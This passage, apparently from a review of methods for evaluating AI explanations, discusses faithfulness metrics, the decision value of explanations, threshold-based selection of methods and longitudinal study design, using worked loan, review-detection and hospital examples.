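Testing usefulness last saves experts' time, and testing fidelity before plausibility would save more. On real images, a plausibility test needs experts to mark what matters, while many fidelity tests need only the model. Testing fidelity first would also be safer, because an unfaithful explanation should be rejected however convincing doctors find it. Plausibility can then help decide what to do next, since a faithful but implausible explanation is a reason to investigate the model.

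The consistency stage has a similar weakness. When an image changes, a model can reach the same answer from different evidence, and a faithful heatmap should then change too. The trial included at least one large change, a rotation of 50 degrees.

### Why measures of faithfulness disagree

Testing fidelity first helps only if researchers can agree on how to measure it. In one example, Lago and colleagues erased the most highlighted part of an image. The model's prediction stayed the same but the heatmap changed a lot, which they took as a sign of higher fidelity. A test based only on the prediction would have counted the same result against the heatmap.

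Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) argue in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that measures of faithfulness disagree because they test different claims. Two common measures apply to explanations that pick out a few important features. *Comprehensiveness* is how far the model's score falls when those features are removed, so a large fall is good. *Sufficiency* is how far the score falls when only those features are kept, so a small fall is good.

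The criteria can conflict. Suppose a loan model adds 0.3 to an applicant's score for a clean record, 0.1 for a steady income and 0.1 for savings, plus another 0.5 for having both a steady income and savings. An applicant with all three scores 1.0. Suppose also that one explanation names income as the reason for this score and another names the record.

| Reason given | Score without that feature | Score with only that feature |
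|---|---|---|
| Steady income | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Clean record | 0.7 | 0.3 |

Income rates higher on comprehensiveness, because removing it lowers the score by 0.6, compared with 0.3 for the record. The record rates higher on sufficiency, because it produces a higher score by itself than income does. Both results are correct, and they differ because "income was the reason" could mean that the applicant needed it or that it was enough.

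A third measure, *infidelity*, applies to explanations that give each feature a number. Evaluators alter the input, use those numbers to predict how much the model's score will change, and average the squared error. This tests another claim, that the numbers describe the size of each feature's effect.

Shanklin and colleagues express each of eight measures as the same three choices: which changed inputs to compare, which model responses count in the explanation's favour, and how to combine the results. They propose justifying each choice by what the explanation is for. This differs from looking for one correct measure or averaging several that test different things.

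Shanklin and colleagues' main example is the notice US lenders must send to explain a refusal. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed choosing the reasons by comparing the applicant with a reference applicant whom the model would approve, using a method similar to SHAP. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the reference should be someone who only just qualifies, since the notice should show where the applicant fell short. The bank's procedure allows such a reference, but its illustration uses a considerably stronger applicant.

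Features that work in combination are harder to treat. In an example by Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy use of credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit applications add 2.5. The bank's method splits the 4 points equally, giving each feature 2, so a notice with two reasons would name missed payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4 points. If the bank's data on credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

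Ranking reasons by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve that case but fail in another. If a penalty applies when *either* of two problems is present, and both are, correcting one changes nothing, so neither would count as a reason. Shanklin and colleagues do not propose a rule that handles both cases, and they have applied their approach only on paper. The approach requires evaluators to say what they are testing, but a lender could still choose the claim that makes its explanations look best. Stating the claim before calculating any scores would make this harder.

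Some disagreement may also come from ordinary measurement error. Removing a feature can produce an input unlike anything the model has seen, so even when evaluators choose the right claim, the model's response may reveal little about how it behaves in normal cases.

### Valuing an explanation by the decisions it improves

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) starts from the decision an explanation is meant to improve. Researchers specify the possible actions, the facts that determine which action is right, and how good or bad each outcome is. Before testing any explanation on people, they can then calculate how much the decision could improve.

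Suppose half of a website's hotel reviews are fake. Someone who knows only this will be right about a review 50% of the time. If the best possible use of the review's text would make them right 90% of the time, the text can add up to 40 percentage points, which Guo and colleagues call the *theoretic value of explanation*. If people are already right 60% of the time without an explanation, an explanation can add up to 30 points, its potential *human-complementary value*. If explanations raise people's accuracy to 66% in an experiment, their *behavioral value* is 6 points, a fifth of the potential 30.

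The 90% in this example is the performance of an ideal decision-maker, who knows how every detail of a review relates to whether it is fake. Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation calculated from the review and the AI's prediction cannot help this decision-maker, who could already work out everything it shows. It can help ordinary people only by drawing their attention to information they would have missed or misused. An explanation can therefore be useful without proving an answer right. For example, a warning that the model is unreliable on a certain kind of case could lead people to rely more on their own knowledge.

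Guo and colleagues used this approach to reanalyse two earlier studies. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. The other used four kinds of explanation and asked people to judge whether book and beer reviews were positive.

| Task | Explanation | Change in accuracy, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Heatmap | +10 (7 to 13) |
| Deceptive hotel reviews | Similar examples | +8 (4 to 11) |
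| Deceptive hotel reviews | Random heatmap | +7 (3 to 10) |
| Positive book reviews | Four kinds | 0 to +1 |
| Positive beer reviews | Four kinds | −2 to 0 |

People were poor at spotting deceptive reviews on their own, so they had plenty of room to improve with help. For the book and beer reviews, the explanations contained almost no useful information beyond what people's own judgements already captured. Guo and colleagues say their method would have predicted the disappointing result before the study. Predictions for new studies would be more convincing, since here they already knew the results.

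The random heatmaps highlighted words unrelated to the model's reasoning, yet they raised accuracy almost as much as the genuine ones. Perhaps any highlighting made people read more carefully.

Faithfulness matters more when the decision is about the model itself. Guo and colleagues also tested whether explanations could help identify models trained on toxic comments. Showing more of the model's internal features raised accuracy by up to 4 points, but the test used a language model instead of human auditors. The same approach could score an explanation by whether it helps a rejected applicant decide to appeal.

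The approach needs cases with known right answers and an agreed value for each outcome. Both are easier to find for hotel reviews than for a biopsy, where someone has to decide how bad an unnecessary procedure is compared with a missed disease. For text and images, researchers also have to group similar cases to estimate the ideal performance, so the result depends partly on the grouping.

### Averages and minimum standards

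Someone who has measured several criteria still has to choose an explanation method. Dembinsky and colleagues found proposals to combine scores using weighted sums or harmonic means, but no agreement on how to combine them. An alternative is to set a minimum score for each criterion and reject any method that falls below it.

In this invented example, a hospital tests two explanation methods at launch, after three months and after nine months. All scores run from 0 to 100, and higher is better.

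| Criterion | Method A: launch, 3 months, 9 months | Method B: launch, 3 months, 9 months |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 90, 90, 88 | 75, 75, 72 |
| Consistency | 88, 88, 86 | 72, 72, 70 |
| Forward simulation | 75, 80, 82 | 65, 70, 72 |
| Wrong AI answers rejected | 70, 58, 45 | 68, 67, 66 |
| Satisfaction | 85, 88, 90 | 62, 64, 65 |
| Average | 81.6, 80.8, 78.2 | 68.4, 69.6, 69.0 |

Method A has the higher average at all three dates, but if the hospital requires at least 60 on every criterion, only method B passes each time. With method A, staff catch fewer of the AI's mistakes over time, and by nine months they accept 55% of its wrong answers, even though their satisfaction has risen. If the hospital had tested only at launch, both methods would have passed and method A would have looked better.

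A harmonic mean gives more weight to low scores, but method A would still score higher at nine months, by 73.0 to 68.9. With a weighted average, method B would come out ahead only if the hospital gave more than 44% of the weight to rejecting wrong answers. The scores are also in different units. One is a share of wrong answers, while another is a rating converted to a scale of 100, and a different conversion would change the average.

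Minimum standards have problems too. A minimum of 70 would reject both methods. If the scores came from 100 decisions, a method whose true score is 60 could easily score 58 by chance, but not 45. Requiring a method to pass many tests also makes it likely that a good method will fail at least one by chance. If it has a 10% chance of failing each of the 15 tests here, and the tests are independent, it has about a 21% chance of passing them all.

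A reasonable compromise is to set minimums only for criteria where a good score elsewhere can't make up for failure, and then use the other criteria to compare the methods that pass. In a hospital, catching wrong answers is an obvious candidate for a minimum, but satisfaction probably isn't. Minimums can't be derived from the data. *Measures for explainable AI* notes that a 90% success rate would be poor for one kind of surgery and remarkable for another, and concludes that such thresholds come from policy.

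### Measuring again over months

In the invented example, the important change appeared only after launch. *Facilitating Longitudinal Interaction Studies of AI Systems* (Long, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that single sessions miss how people's use of AI tools develops. But when measurements are repeated, scores can change for reasons unrelated to the quality of the explanations.

People may rate a new tool highly because it is new or because they expect it to help. A comparison group that gets the same AI without explanations would show how much of the change in ratings comes from the tool in general rather than from its explanations. Meyers and colleagues found that asking the same question twice can lower ratings, so both groups need to answer equally often.

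*Learning and forgetting.* Staff who see the right answers will learn to predict a model even if its explanations are useless. They may also remember test cases, so each test needs new cases of similar difficulty. Researchers can test people without the explanations after a break to find out what they have retained. They should also test how well people do the task without any AI, since some of the dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand.

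*Model updates.* An update can make someone's predictions wrong even if they understood the old version well. Researchers need to record which version each person used and run both versions on a fixed set of cases, so they can tell whether the person forgot something or the model changed. They should also test faithfulness again, because an explanation method that is faithful to one version may not be faithful to the next.

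Dropout can raise average ratings without anyone changing their mind, because people who dislike the explanations may stop using them. Suppose 50 people rate an explanation 2 out of 5 and another 50 rate it 4, for an average of 3. If 30 of the dissatisfied people leave, the average rises to about 3.4. Researchers can avoid mistaking this rise for a change in opinion by comparing each person's ratings with their own earlier ones and by asking those who left why they did.

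*Tuning to the test.* Developers who know how researchers will score explanations can raise the score without improving the explanations, as with selection for approval. Dembinsky and colleagues note that some methods already optimise the properties that researchers later use to evaluate them. The study of fake reviews in *Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations* has a similar problem. The researchers told a language model to write a "convincing, trustworthy explanation", then asked people which explanation was more convincing and which increased their trust. People strongly preferred the language model's explanations, but the study did not test whether they got better at spotting fake reviews. Keeping some test cases and measures secret from developers would help, if researchers replace them once they become known.

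All this takes users' time. *Measures for explainable AI* suggests asking a few trust questions after individual cases or groups of cases, and giving the full scale only partway through and at the end. It also cites earlier research suggesting that people need fewer than ten cases to form a reasonable understanding of an AI system and begin to trust it. If so, a short study can show how that understanding begins, but not whether it lasts through an update or months of routine use.

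Repeated scoring of this kind is still largely a proposal. Long and colleagues present a plan for a workshop rather than results, and list keeping participants and dealing with software changes among the unsolved practical problems. The long studies of radiation planning and infant screening show that researchers can follow professionals for a year or more, but these studies relied mainly on interviews and observation. A similar study could add a short test every few months, with new cases and some planted mistakes. It could also add a comparison group that sees the AI's answers without explanations.
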